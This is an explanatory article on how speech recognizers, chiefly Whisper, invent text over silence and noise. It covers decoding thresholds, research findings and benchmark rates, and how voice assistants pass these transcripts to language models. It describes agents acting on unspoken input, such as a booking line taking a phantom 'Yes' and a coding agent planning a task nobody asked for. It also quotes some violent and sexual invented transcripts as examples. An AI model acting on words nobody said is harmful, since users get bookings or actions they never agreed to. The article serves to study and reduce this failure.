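# Invented words in speech transcripts and the language models that act on them

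## Voice assistants that turn speech into text before answering

A cascaded voice assistant runs separate programs in sequence. A speech-recognition model (the recognizer) transcribes the user's audio, a language model answers the transcript, and a speech synthesizer reads the answer aloud. The language model receives only the transcript, not the audio. Recognizers sometimes write sentences that nobody spoke in response to a pause, a hum or the sound of an empty room.

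On a call to a medical booking line, the automated agent offered the caller Wednesday, May 6, at 7:40 AM and asked, "Does that work for you?" The next entry in the log was a user message, "Yes." In *A message never spoken was sent to our end*, emilia told the company hosting the agent that nobody had said it. A language model that receives a "Yes" at that point in a conversation will normally book the appointment.

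In the forum post *Antigravity hallucinates completely new tasks when it receives empty/silent audio*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, describes sending it a silent clip while trying out microphones. The transcript of the clip was a detailed request for a "minimalist" and "premium" home automation dashboard that could switch between light and dark modes. The agent had drawn up implementation plans and task lists before the user could stop it. It is unclear which model wrote the transcript.

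### The chain, part by part

OpenAI's *Voice agents* lists three stages in such a chain: speech-to-text, the agent workflow, and text-to-speech. A working assistant also needs a few other parts.

1. The microphone turns sound into a stream of numbers. A log from Home Assistant, an open-source program for running a smart home, shows a typical format: 16,000 samples a second, 16 bits each, one channel. A user posted the log in the forum thread *Sentence Conversation Trigger not matching*.
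2. A voice activity detector (VAD), a small separate model, takes in the stream and marks which stretches contain speech. A further rule, which engineers call endpointing, waits to see whether the user has finished. LiveKit's *Turn detection and interruption handling*, a guide from a maker of voice-agent software, puts the VAD first, then endpointing, then the reply. Out of this stage come a piece of audio and a signal that it is the assistant's turn.
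3. The recognizer takes in the audio and writes a string of text. In the Home Assistant log the string was "Where are the dogs?"
4. The language model takes in the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the new string, which the software files as the user's message. It writes either a reply or a tool call, a structured command by which a language model makes other software act. The string that left the recognizer in the Home Assistant log and the string that reached the language model are identical, down to a stray space at the front.
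5. Ordinary software executes the tool call and hands back the result as text, from which the language model writes its reply. OpenAI's sample program has a tool that takes the name of a city and returns a sentence about the weather. A bank's assistant might have one that sends a payment.
6. The synthesizer takes in the text of the reply and produces audio.

Voice assistants have trouble deciding when a user has finished speaking. Stanford HAI's *Is It My Turn Yet?* describes Amazon's Alexa treating a pause for thought as the end of the user's turn, as all dialog agents did when the article was written. An agent can also miss a short answer. Campbell's *Debugging short utterances in voice agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks "Do you like toast?" and stays silent when the user says "No". If developers loosen the speech detector to catch one-syllable answers, it will probably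 also pass more coughs, clicks and echoes to the recognizer.

Sometimes the recognizer receives only silence. OpenAI's sample program feeds its chain 72,000 zeros as the audio, which is three seconds of silence at 24,000 samples a second. The zeros are obviously a placeholder for a real recording, but if a developer runs the program unchanged, the only correct transcript is an empty one.

The language model at step 4 has been through safety training, a later round of training in which developers use example conversations and ratings of the model's replies to teach it to refuse harmful requests, respond with care to signs of danger such as talk of suicide, and follow legitimate instructions. Developers disclose little about the exact mix of training data, but the user messages in it are mostly written text, typed by people or, in some cases, composed by other models to resemble typed messages.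 A threat or request in these messages is normally intentional. An invented sentence in a transcript looks the same, but nobody said it. It can lead to an unwarranted refusal (a refusal, warning or flag over words the user never said) or to an unwarranted action (a reply or tool call that carries out such words). The Antigravity plans were an unwarranted action, though a harmless one.

An audio language model takes in sound directly, without a separate transcript. OpenAI says the model behind its Realtime API "works directly with audio", and that model can call tools itself. For new conversational applications, OpenAI's *Audio and voice* now recommends GPT-Live, which can listen while it speaks and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* lists a GPT-Live model for ChatGPT's own voice feature. The company still points developers to a chain that transcribes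 speech first when they want to add a voice to an existing text agent or inspect the text between stages. Direct audio doesn't remove the risk of errors, though. In *Gemini Live API models 'inputTranscription' hallucinations*, a developer testing Google's audio model reported replies to input that no user had given. GPT-Live's backend model also depends on what GPT-Live passes to it.

### Whisper

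Much of the evidence on invented text concerns the speech recognizer Whisper, which OpenAI released as open source on 21 September 2022. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Whisper* (2022), the company trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web with matching text, about a third of it in languages other than English. Whisper cuts audio into 30-second chunks and converts each into a spectrogram, which shows the frequencies present at each moment. An encoder processes the spectrogram, and a decoder writes the text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on the audio and the text written so far.

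Developers still download OpenAI's Whisper in very large numbers four years after its release. In August 2026, the page for a smaller version, *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 7.8 million downloads in a month. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives about 4.6 million a month for the full-size large-v3, compared with 568,000 for the nearest open rival, NVIDIA's Parakeet. In October 2024, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) put monthly downloads of one recent version at 4.2 million and quoted a Hugging Face engineer who said Whisper was used in everything from call centers to voice assistants.

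Zolkepli concludes from download counts that most production systems run Whisper. That is plausible, but downloads don't measure use, since one company may download the model a thousand times and another may download it once and serve a million callers. Zolkepli's reasons for Whisper's continued use are more convincing because they don't depend on accuracy. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 makes fewer errors on the 25 languages it covers, but Whisper covers 99, handles speakers who switch languages mid-sentence, and has a licence that lets businesses build it into products without asking permission.

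On its page for large-v3-turbo, OpenAI warns that the output may include "texts that are not actually spoken in the audio input" and recommends against using the model in "decision-making contexts". That recommendation seems to apply to assistants that can book, buy or send things based on a transcript.

### Invented text and other errors

Invented text, which researchers usually call hallucination, means fluent words in a transcript that match nothing spoken in the audio. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) start from a looser definition, text "that is nonsensical, or unfaithful to the provided source input", which would include many ordinary mistakes. However, they counted only whole phrases and sentences with no basis in the recording.

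One of their clips shows the difference. The speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April 2023 Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The first sentence is a mistaken transcription of real speech, but nothing in the clip corresponds to the second. When the researchers ran the same clip again in May, the first sentence was identical, but the invented one was now about dipping sticks in egg wash.

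The table compares invented text with three errors that people easily confuse with it. The lines about the bread and the prince come from Koenecke and colleagues, and the other two are made-up examples.

| Error | Spoken | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | pick the bread | Take the bread |
| Dropped word | do not lock the door | do lock the door |
| Repetition loop | turn it up | turn it up up up up up up |
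| Invented text | danced with the prince and... | danced with the prince and... Thank you for watching! |

Invented text reads like something a person would say, but there is no original request behind it for a language model to guess. When a request is misheard or shortened, the model can often guess the original from context, and a loop is usually recognizable as a fault. These other errors can still be more harmful. A dropped "not", for example, can do more harm than an invented "thank you".

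A user message that consists entirely of invented text is an invented user turn. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) relays a bug report that Whisper, when set to Arabic, transcribes complete silence as the subtitle credit "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" every time. Running the clip twice and comparing the transcripts would miss this error, because the output doesn't change. In *Issues with voice input via microphone on Android*, a ChatGPT user reports that "Subscribe to the channel, like, and share this video" appeared in place of the words they spoke, so in that case the system lost real speech as well as inventing text.

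It can be hard to tell whether a word in a transcript was invented. On a call of 18 May 2026, "Yeah." entered the conversation as a user message while the assistant was still reading out a notice about recording. In *Caller-side audio hallucination*, rod007vrr reported this to Vapi, whose platform ran the call, after listening to the recording and hearing nothing that could account for the word. Vapi's support staff replied that the assistant's own voice had probably leaked into the caller's channel, triggered the voice activity detector (VAD) and reached the recognizer as a real sound resembling "Yeah". The recognizer was a Deepgram model, so the problem is not limited to Whisper. If the support staff are right, the recognizer misheard a real sound, and the word is not strictly invented. But they inferred the echo largely from the recognizer's confidence score of 0.86 and left the customer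 to check the raw audio, and a high score is weak evidence that anyone spoke. In either case, the language model received a "Yeah" that the user never said.

### Word error rate

Researchers grade recognizers by word error rate (WER). They line up the transcript with what the speaker actually said, count the words that differ, and divide:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words substituted, $D$ the number deleted, $I$ the number inserted, and $N$ the number actually spoken. Each invented word counts as one error in $I$, so a made-up "suicide" counts the same as an extra "the".

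Over a long recording this makes invention nearly invisible. Take an hour of speech at 150 words a minute, 9,000 words in all, and a recognizer with a WER of 3.5%, which is what Zolkepli measured for Whisper large-v3 on LibriSpeech, a standard test set of English read aloud. That comes to 315 wrong words. Now insert the nine-word clause about the mixing bowl:

$$\frac{315}{9000} = 3.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{315 + 9}{9000} = 3.6\%$$

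Few people choosing a recognizer would notice a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. But in the clip the clause came from, the speaker said six words, and Whisper got two of them wrong and added nine, so the WER is $(2 + 0 + 9)/6$, or 183%. Most messages to a voice assistant are about as long as that clip, while developers picking a recognizer compare averages over thousands of words.

The average also doesn't show how often a user will encounter invented phrases. Koenecke and colleagues found them in roughly 1% of their clips, which were each about a sentence long. If every sentence carried that risk independently, a conversation of 100 sentences would have a 63% chance of containing at least one invention ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Inventions probably cluster around pauses and noise, so the true chance will vary a lot between speakers.

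The formula is undefined for silence, because $N$ is zero when nobody speaks. A recognizer that writes "Thank you for watching" over an empty room scores 4/0, and one that correctly writes nothing scores 0/0. Testers can add up errors and spoken words over a whole test set before dividing, but then the four invented words barely change the total, as in the mixing bowl example. More often the problem never arises, because the people who compile speech test sets cut the recordings down to the stretches with speech. To measure invention over non-speech audio (silence, room tone, noise or music), researchers instead count the share of clips on which the recognizer writes any words. Whisper large-v3, which scored 3.5% on LibriSpeech, wrote words over 26 of Zolkepli's 42 clips of room tone.

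## Why a recognizer writes words when nobody speaks

Whisper's decoder is itself a language model, like the one behind a chatbot, but it also takes in the encoder's numerical summary of the sound. Radford, Kim and colleagues, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, OpenAI's paper on Whisper, call it an "audio-conditional language model". If $x$ is the audio and $y$ is a transcript of $T$ tokens, the decoder gives that transcript the probability

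$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the tokens before it and the audio. After "Where are the", the text alone leaves "keys", "kids" and "dogs" all fairly likely. If the speaker said "dogs", the audio raises that word's probability to nearly 1.

A silent clip gives the recognizer no evidence for any particular word. The probabilities at each step must still add up to 1, though, so some token always has the highest probability. Once the decoder writes that token, it becomes part of the context and makes the next one easier to predict. For example, "watching" is a likely next word after "Thank you for", even without sound.

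Even when someone is speaking, a recognizer can replace the spoken word with a more likely one. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, made 700 synthetic recordings that each contained an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote a more plausible word in 153 of them. Qwen2-Audio, which joins the same encoder to a much larger language model, did so in 251. The researchers designed the sentences to provoke this error, so these aren't everyday rates. They also found that some of the bias towards plausible words arises in the encoder, not only in the decoder.

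### What the training data paired with silence

Radford and colleagues cut audio from the web into 30-second segments and paired each with the part of the transcript that fell within it. Subtitles include lines that nobody speaks, such as a translator's credit or a request to subscribe, and these often appear at the end of a video, over music or silence. A recognizer trained on such pairs is likely to write a credit whenever the audio resembles the end of a video. When the audio has no words, the recognizer therefore tends to write text that accompanied wordless audio in training, which can be quite different from the most common sentences in the language.

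OpenAI hasn't released the training data, so outsiders can't count the credit lines in it. But the transcripts are good evidence that it contains them. Besides the Arabic credit to Nancy Qunqar, Healy relays a report of German transcripts that credit the broadcaster ZDF, and neither name could have come from the audio.

Whisper's development provides more direct evidence. The model kept writing plausible names for the people speaking, and they were almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues, who had the training data, traced this to transcripts that label each speaker, although it is rarely possible to tell who is talking from 30 seconds of audio. They removed the behaviour by briefly training Whisper further on transcripts without speaker labels. They don't describe a similar step for credits and sign-offs.

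The researchers' filters would probably have let through a credit that a human wrote in the right language and at the right moment. The filters removed transcripts that looked machine-generated or were in a different language from the audio. The researchers also inspected large sources with high error rates and dropped the poor ones, many of which had partial or badly timed transcripts.

In the notes published with the code, OpenAI (2022) offered a more general hypothesis that the models mix predicting the next word with transcribing the audio because they have general knowledge of language. This explains why invented text is fluent, but the training data is needed to explain why so much of it consists of phrases from the end of videos.

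The problem may spread to other recognizers, because developers often train new ones on Whisper's transcripts. Zolkepli argues that filtering out transcripts with invented words doesn't solve it, because the remaining training data has almost no examples where the right answer is an empty transcript.

### The no-speech marker

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on a sample of the segments that contained no speech, teaching it to write a special no-speech marker in place of a transcript. During transcription, the code removes this marker from the tokens the decoder may choose and only records its probability. Zolkepli's claim that silence "is not a token it can emit" is therefore true of Whisper as people run it, but not of its training.

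The code then starts the transcript with markers for the language and the task, whether or not anyone has spoken. In training, transcripts of segments with text began with these markers, while segments without speech got the no-speech marker instead. The decoder therefore continues the transcript of a silent clip as if the clip had a subtitle.

Suppose the training data contained 1,000 near-silent segments. Of these, 900 had no text and 100 had a subtitle, and 60 of the subtitles began with "Thank you for watching". A decoder that fitted this data well would give the no-speech marker a probability of 0.9. Once the code has inserted the language marker, only the 100 subtitled segments matter, so the probability of "Thank" is 0.6. Whisper can therefore assign a high probability to silence and still write a sentence with high confidence. This follows from the training format, but the real proportions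 are unknown.

Two other rules in the code also make it harder for the decoder to write nothing, or something harmless:

- By default, Whisper can't write brackets or musical notes. OpenAI blocked them to keep out text that nobody spoke, such as "[DAVID]" before a line of dialogue. This also rules out "[music]", which a language model could easily have recognized as a caption.
- When Whisper writes without timestamps, the decoder can't end the transcript at the very first token. This may be why every OpenAI model that Zolkepli tested wrote at least a full stop on every clip without speech.

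### Whisper's checks and their default values

If a clip is shorter than Whisper's 30-second window, the code pads it with silence, so 28 seconds of silence follow a two-second "yes". For a longer recording, the code slides the window forward, using timestamps that the decoder writes along with the text.

For each window, the code calculates three numbers. The no-speech probability is the probability of the no-speech marker before the decoder has written any text. The average log-probability measures how predictable the decoder found its own text:

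$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \ln P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The extra token is the marker that ends the transcript. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. The compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after standard compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio is a sign of a loop.

The first four defaults in the table come from the code that OpenAI released in 2022. Documentation for a later version, hosted on Mintlify, lists the same four values and adds the last two settings.

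| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No-speech threshold | 0.6 | Above this, the code may treat the window as silent |
| Log-probability threshold | −1.0 | Below this, the attempt fails |
| Compression threshold | 2.4 | Above this, the attempt fails |
| Temperatures | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | After a failure, the code tries again at the next value |
| Use of previous text | On | The decoder also receives text from earlier windows |
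| Hallucination silence threshold | Off | If on, the code skips long silences around suspicious words |

Some installations lack these checks. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, has no setting for any of the three thresholds or for the use of previous text.

The compression test catches only long runs of repeated text. By a rough calculation, "Thank you." four times in a row has a compression ratio of about 2.0 and passes, while a fifth repetition raises the ratio to about 2.6 and fails. A single invented sentence doesn't repeat, so it passes easily.

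### How a fluent invention gets past the skip rule

The code drops a window as silent only if two conditions hold:

$$\text{no-speech probability} > 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{\ell} \le -1$$

If the text has a good average log-probability, the code keeps it however high the no-speech probability is.

Take the silent clip from the made-up training data above, with a no-speech probability of 0.9. The decoder writes "Thank you for watching!" as five tokens and then the end marker. Suppose their probabilities are 0.6, 0.95, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. Then

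$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\ln 0.6 + \ln 0.95 + \ln 0.7 + \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.6 + \ln 0.9}{6} = \frac{-1.64}{6} \approx -0.27$$

The no-speech probability is well above 0.6, but −0.27 is also well above −1, so the sentence stays in the transcript. The attempt passed both tests, so the code doesn't try again.

Real speech can have almost the same average log-probability as the invented sentence. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, a reference page for its paid transcription service, includes a sample record for the sentence "The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer day". Its average log-probability is −0.29, and its no-speech probability is 0.01, compared with 0.9 for the invented sentence. The no-speech probability clearly separates the two sentences, but the skip rule lets the log-probability override it.

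The rule does remove invented text whose tokens have low probability. If the typical token had a probability of 30%, the average log probability would be −1.2 and the code would drop the window. Fluent inventions get through, and a language model is also more likely to treat them as real messages.

Radford and colleagues included the second condition because they found that the no-speech probability alone wasn't enough to identify silence. A rule based only on that probability would delete real speech whenever it was wrongly high. With the combined rule, Whisper's average word error rate on seven sets of long recordings fell from 10.6% to 10.2%. But those recordings, such as talks, podcasts and earnings calls, are mostly speech, so the improvement is little evidence of how the rule performs on an empty room.

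### Retries at higher temperature

At temperature 0, the decoder picks the most probable tokens. At a higher temperature $\tau$, it picks tokens at random, with chances proportional to $P^{1/\tau}$. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, the first is 243 times as likely to be picked at $\tau = 0.2$, but only three times as likely at $\tau = 1$. This randomness can break a loop, but it doesn't make the text match the audio. If the last attempt also fails, the only test left in the code is the skip rule.

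Retries may help explain why some invented text changes from run to run. When Koenecke and colleagues transcribed their bread-and-peanut-butter clip again, the invented sentence was different. Random sampling would produce such a change, but OpenAI may also have changed its service between the two runs. The Arabic credit is the same every time, as expected of a sentence that passes at temperature 0.

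In the 2022 code, a retry could also preserve invented text that the skip rule would have removed. Suppose a silent window has a no-speech probability of 0.9 and the first attempt has an average log probability of −1.3. The skip rule would drop that attempt, but the code applied the rule only after the retries. If the retry at temperature 0.4 averaged −0.8, the code stopped there and kept the text.

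OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* later cancelled the retries in such cases. Its stated purpose was to avoid unnecessary computation, but the change also closed this gap. However, it cancelled retries after failed compression tests too. Loops often have a good log-probability because each repetition is easy to predict. The recognizer could therefore keep a loop over silence without retrying or skipping it. OpenAI's *Bugfix* limited the cancellation to attempts that fail the log-probability test.

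### How one invention leads to another

By default, the decoder also receives the text of earlier windows, up to 223 tokens. Radford and colleagues included previous text in training, hoping it would help with unclear audio. For example, a name is easier to recognize if it already came up a minute ago.

An invented sentence is carried forward in the same way. Suppose the silent window that produced "Thank you for watching!" comes just before another silent window, again with a no-speech probability of 0.9. Without the previous text, the decoder's best sentence might average −1.2, and the code would drop it. With "Thank you for watching!" as previous text, the decoder assigns a higher probability to the same sentence or another sign-off. If the average rises to −0.5, the code keeps this sentence too, and the decoder starts the third window with two invented sentences as previous text.

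The compression test doesn't detect this repetition because the code runs it on each window separately. The code clears the carried text only after a window that needed a temperature above 0.5, so high-confidence invented text, accepted at temperature 0, is always carried into the next window.

Giving the model the previous text lowered the average error rate in Radford and colleagues' tests from 10.2% to 10.0%, but raised the rate on clips from Stephen Colbert's talk show from 4.6% to 6.2%. The Mintlify documentation warns that this setting can trap the model in "failure loops" and suggests turning it off if the output repeats.

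Most messages to a voice assistant fit into one window, so this matters more for dictation and recordings of meetings. However, developers can also supply their own starting text, such as the documentation's example, "This is a medical lecture about cardiology." When the audio is silent, a text like that would be the most specific information the decoder had, so it would probably push any invented words towards medicine.

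### What researchers have found inside recognizers

The account so far comes mostly from Whisper's code and outputs. Glazer and colleagues used linear probes to study the decoder's internal state. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a model to see whether they contain some piece of information.

To predict hallucination, researchers trained a probe to tell transcripts with no errors from those with the highest word error rates, using the decoder's state at the final token. At layer 22 of 32, it classified 93.4% of the LibriSpeech transcripts correctly. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it got 88.1% right.

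These figures are less informative about invented text than they appear. The probe learned to recognize a high word error rate, so a badly misheard sentence counted as a hallucination. The researchers also compared only the best transcripts with the worst, which are the easiest to tell apart. The sample was small (the paper gives a total of 400 transcripts, but its counts of 150 good and 200 bad add up to 350). The probe uses the final token, so it works only after the decoder has written the text.

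A second probe is more relevant to silence. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 clips of speech and 400 of noise, music and other sounds, focusing on non-speech clips that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. A probe on any layer from 10 to 28 separated the two groups perfectly. The decoder's state apparently encodes that nobody is speaking even while the decoder writes a sentence. This fits the high no-speech probability in the worked example.

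The perfect score should be interpreted with some caution. The speech and the other sounds came from different collections, so the probe may have learned to tell one kind of recording from another. The final state also reflects the text the decoder has just written, so the probe may have learned to tell audiobook prose from "Thank you". The experiment doesn't cover inventions during a pause in real speech, where speech and non-speech share a window. A probe can also show that information is present, but not why the decoder fails to use it.

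In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to break the link between audio and text. They used two NVIDIA recognizers built on Conformer, a type of audio encoder. The first, a CTC model, derives text from each short slice of audio without using the text it has already produced. The second, an RNN-T model, adds a small network that processes the text so far. They bypassed one block of the encoder at a time, passing its input straight to the next stage, and transcribed 200 recordings in each of seven conditions, including clean speech, echo and foreign accents.

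Bypassing a middle block made little difference, but bypassing the last one increased the share of transcripts that diverged from the speech. That share rose by 94 to 99 percentage points in the CTC model and by 42 to 88 points in the RNN-T model. Nearly all the divergent transcripts had no run of four words in common with what the speaker said.

But the transcripts weren't fluent. The CTC model mostly produced garble, such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", and the RNN-T model got stuck in loops. A language model judged 354 outputs from the experiments and classed none as fluent invention. Only 120 of those outputs came from a bypassed last block. The rest included control runs and a separate experiment on the RNN-T model's text network.

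Sayed and colleagues conclude that losing the link to the audio is necessary for fluent invention but not sufficient. If they are right, a recognizer also needs a decoder that can produce fluent sentences on its own, as Whisper's can. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, since it involved neither Whisper nor silent clips. Bypassing a block also gives the rest of the model numbers unlike any it received in training, whereas Whisper's training probably included many examples of silence paired with a subtitle.

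The two Conformer models occasionally invented fluent text without any interference. When a speaker said that many things about birds "still look like a dinosaur", the RNN-T model transcribed the ending as "look like a diamond sword". Bypassing a block didn't reproduce these errors, so the study doesn't establish what causes them. One way to isolate the decoder's role would be to run Whisper's encoder on silent clips with a simpler output stage in place of the decoder. In 2022, Radford and colleagues suggested training a version of Whisper without its decoder, though they wanted to find out why the model handles difficult audio so well.

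## What recognizers invent, and how often

Measured rates of invented text are much higher for recordings without speech than for recordings of people talking. In 2023, Whisper added invented phrases to about 1% of transcripts of people talking. Later studies of its large-v3 model found text in 21% to 100% of clips without speech.

### The first large study

Koenecke and colleagues used nearly 40 hours of English interviews from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke. Interviewers asked the 437 participants about their lives and had them retell fairy tales or describe a series of pictures. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group. The archive's licence allows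 only research use, so OpenAI probably didn't train Whisper on these recordings.

The researchers sent every segment through OpenAI's paid Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May, with the language set to English and the temperature at 0. Invented text often changed between runs, while the transcript of real speech mostly stayed the same, so a program picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 of them.

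Between them, the 187 segments had 312 transcripts with invented text. It follows that 125 segments went wrong in both runs and 62 in only one. The paper says that 1.4% of transcriptions contained inventions, but that is actually the share of segments:

$$\frac{187}{13{,}140} = 1.42\% \text{ of segments} \qquad\qquad \frac{312}{26{,}280} = 1.19\% \text{ of transcripts}$$

The share of segments counts any segment that went wrong in either of two attempts, so a third attempt would raise it. A voice assistant normally transcribes a message once, so 1.19%, or about one message in 84, is the better guide.

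### What the invented sentences said

The researchers sorted the 312 transcripts by the harm the invented words could do. They put 38% into at least one of three groups.

| Group | Share | What the speaker was describing | What Whisper added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual content or stereotypes | 19% | A boy about to take an umbrella | "he didn't have a terror knife so he killed a number of people" |
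| False names, relationships or health conditions | 13% | A firefighter or other rescuer on the way | "at least one worker who sustained critical shock" |
| False authority, such as a YouTuber's sign-off or a web link | 8% | A ball landing in a father's lap | A suggestion to visit the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency |

The remaining 62% were mostly loops and extra text that the researchers considered confusing but less harmful.

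The kind of harm can apparently change from one run to the next. One speaker described a girl who called her father to get "little Fluffy" down from a tree. The paper quotes two transcripts of this sentence, probably the April and May transcripts of a single segment. One continues with "The others sat next to her and fondled her." and the other with "That's my daughter."

Invented text appeared in 1.19% of transcripts, and 19% of those contained text from the violence group, or about one transcript in 440 overall. A service that handled a million similar messages a day would produce roughly 2,300 such transcripts daily. That estimate applies only to the 2023 model and to a similar mix of speakers, in which people with a speech impairment produced over 40% of the segments.

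The groups reflect harm to a human reader or to the speaker's reputation, so they are a poor guide to what a language model might do with the text. A made-up "okay" would count as harmless under this grouping, but an assistant that has just asked whether to send a payment could treat it as consent.

### Aphasia and pauses

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. The gap remained among speakers of similar age, gender, race and education.

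Koenecke and colleagues suggest that pauses are the reason. A VAD found no voice in 41% of the average aphasia segment, compared with 15% for the control group. But within each group, the segments with invented text were only slightly more silent than the rest:

- **Aphasia:** 42.4% silent with invented text, 40.6% without
- **Control:** 16.2% silent with invented text, 15.4% without

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor separately. In that model, raising the silent share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of an invention by about 1.3, and ten more spoken words multiply them by about 1.75. When the researchers also matched segments on speaking rate and silent share, the gap between the groups was wider, at about 2% against 0.6%. (The paper prints these as 0.02% and 0.006%, but 0.02% of the 2,352 matched segments would be less than one segment.)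 Pauses probably explain part of the difference, but something else about aphasic speech, perhaps broken-off words or unusual sentences, seems to matter too.

An experiment with longer gaps gives stronger evidence that non-speech audio causes inventions. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) used 80 spoken clips, averaging about 10 seconds, that Whisper large-v3 transcribed correctly. It added other sounds before the speech, after it, or on both sides.

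| Length of added sound | Transcripts with detected inventions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% |

Pure silence led to inventions nearly as often as other sounds did (17.1% against 21.1% over all lengths). The researchers counted only loops and phrases from a list of known inventions, so the true rates are probably higher. The rate rose most sharply once a file exceeded 30 seconds, the length of Whisper's window. An assistant that closes the user's turn after a second of silence should therefore get few inventions of this kind, while one that records a long dictation with pauses will get many more.

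### What the 2023 count missed

The detection method of Koenecke and colleagues missed any invention that came out the same in both runs, and they acknowledge that their count is probably too low as a result. It probably misses stock phrases most often, since "Thank you for watching!" is more likely to repeat word for word than a story about a knife. The true share of false authority may therefore be well above 8%. The researchers also left out text in the wrong language. One English speaker's transcript contained a repeating Chinese phrase and ended with the Chinese for "thanks for watching", even though they had set the language to English.

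In December 2023 the researchers reran the 187 segments, and only 12 (6%) still produced inventions. Retesting only the failures makes a system look better, because some of the failures were bad luck. But about 80% of the segments that failed in one of the earlier runs had also failed in the other, so luck can't explain such a large drop. The researchers attribute it to an update to Whisper in late November. They also reran 250 segments chosen at random and found one new invention. With so few segments, the true rate of new inventions could have been anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

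The comparison with other companies' recognizers is weaker because the researchers chose the 187 segments for Whisper's failures on them. None of six systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented text on these segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But a recognizer that invented text as often as Whisper, on unrelated segments, would do so only about twice in 187 segments on average, and would have an 11% chance of not doing so at all. It is unlikely that all six avoided it by chance, but the result is little evidence about any one of them. Google's older system transcribed all 13,140 segments, but the researchers reported its results only for the 187.

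### Recordings without speech

If nobody speaks in a recording, any words in the transcript are invented, so researchers don't need repeated runs to find them. Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of sounds from YouTube, and 9,301 were silence or artificial noise. They removed music and any file whose labels suggested a human voice. They set the language to English and the temperature to 0, and ignored output with no letters or numbers. Whisper produced words for 121,378 files, or 40.3%.

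The type of sound made a moderate difference, with rates from 31% for background sounds to 49% for sounds of unclear origin. Length seemed to matter more. The researchers cut or joined 200 of the files to set lengths and found invented words in the transcripts of 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips. The high rate at one second is a problem for voice assistants, because a cough or click that gets past the VAD makes a clip about that long. But the 12% is hard to reconcile with rates of around 40% on the ten-second AudioSet clips. The 200 files also produced invented words 70.5% of the time at their original lengths, so they weren't typical of the collection.

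Zolkepli's benchmark from September 2026 is much smaller, but its sources are easier to check. It has 42 clips of room tone (six noise levels at seven lengths), 600 clips from the Free Music Archive, and 1,168 clips of everyday sounds from the FSD50K collection, all with labels that confirm there is no voice. The table shows how often OpenAI's unmodified models wrote words.

| Audio | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo |
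|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

All three models wrote at least a full stop on every clip. The result for everyday sounds is the most reliable. With only 42 clips of room tone, the true rate for large-v3 could be between about 47% and 75%. Some of the music may include singing, so Whisper could have been transcribing real lyrics. The newer models do better than large-v2, but they still write words on most clips.

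Zolkepli also looked for failures in existing collections, using 8,000 clips from each. A clip counted as a failure if large-v3 output words where a voice activity detector found no speech, or repeated a token at least six times in a row.

| Collection | Content | Clips with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube sounds | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings recorded from a distance | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 0.41% |
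| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |
| People's Speech (clean) | Curated read speech | 0.01% |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both draw on YouTube, but GigaSpeech contains only the parts where someone is talking. A developer who tests a recognizer on a typical speech collection will therefore see almost no invented words, even if the recognizer writes sentences whenever no one is talking.

From these searches, Zolkepli assembled 4,421 real-world clips in which a voice activity detector found no speech. All three OpenAI models produced words for nearly every clip. The large-v3 result is circular, since Zolkepli used that model to find the clips, but the results for the other two suggest that audio that makes one Whisper model invent words usually does the same to the others. Looping was less consistent across models. Zolkepli collected clips on which large-v3 looped, and the turbo model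 looped on only 17.2% of them.

### Why the published rates differ so much

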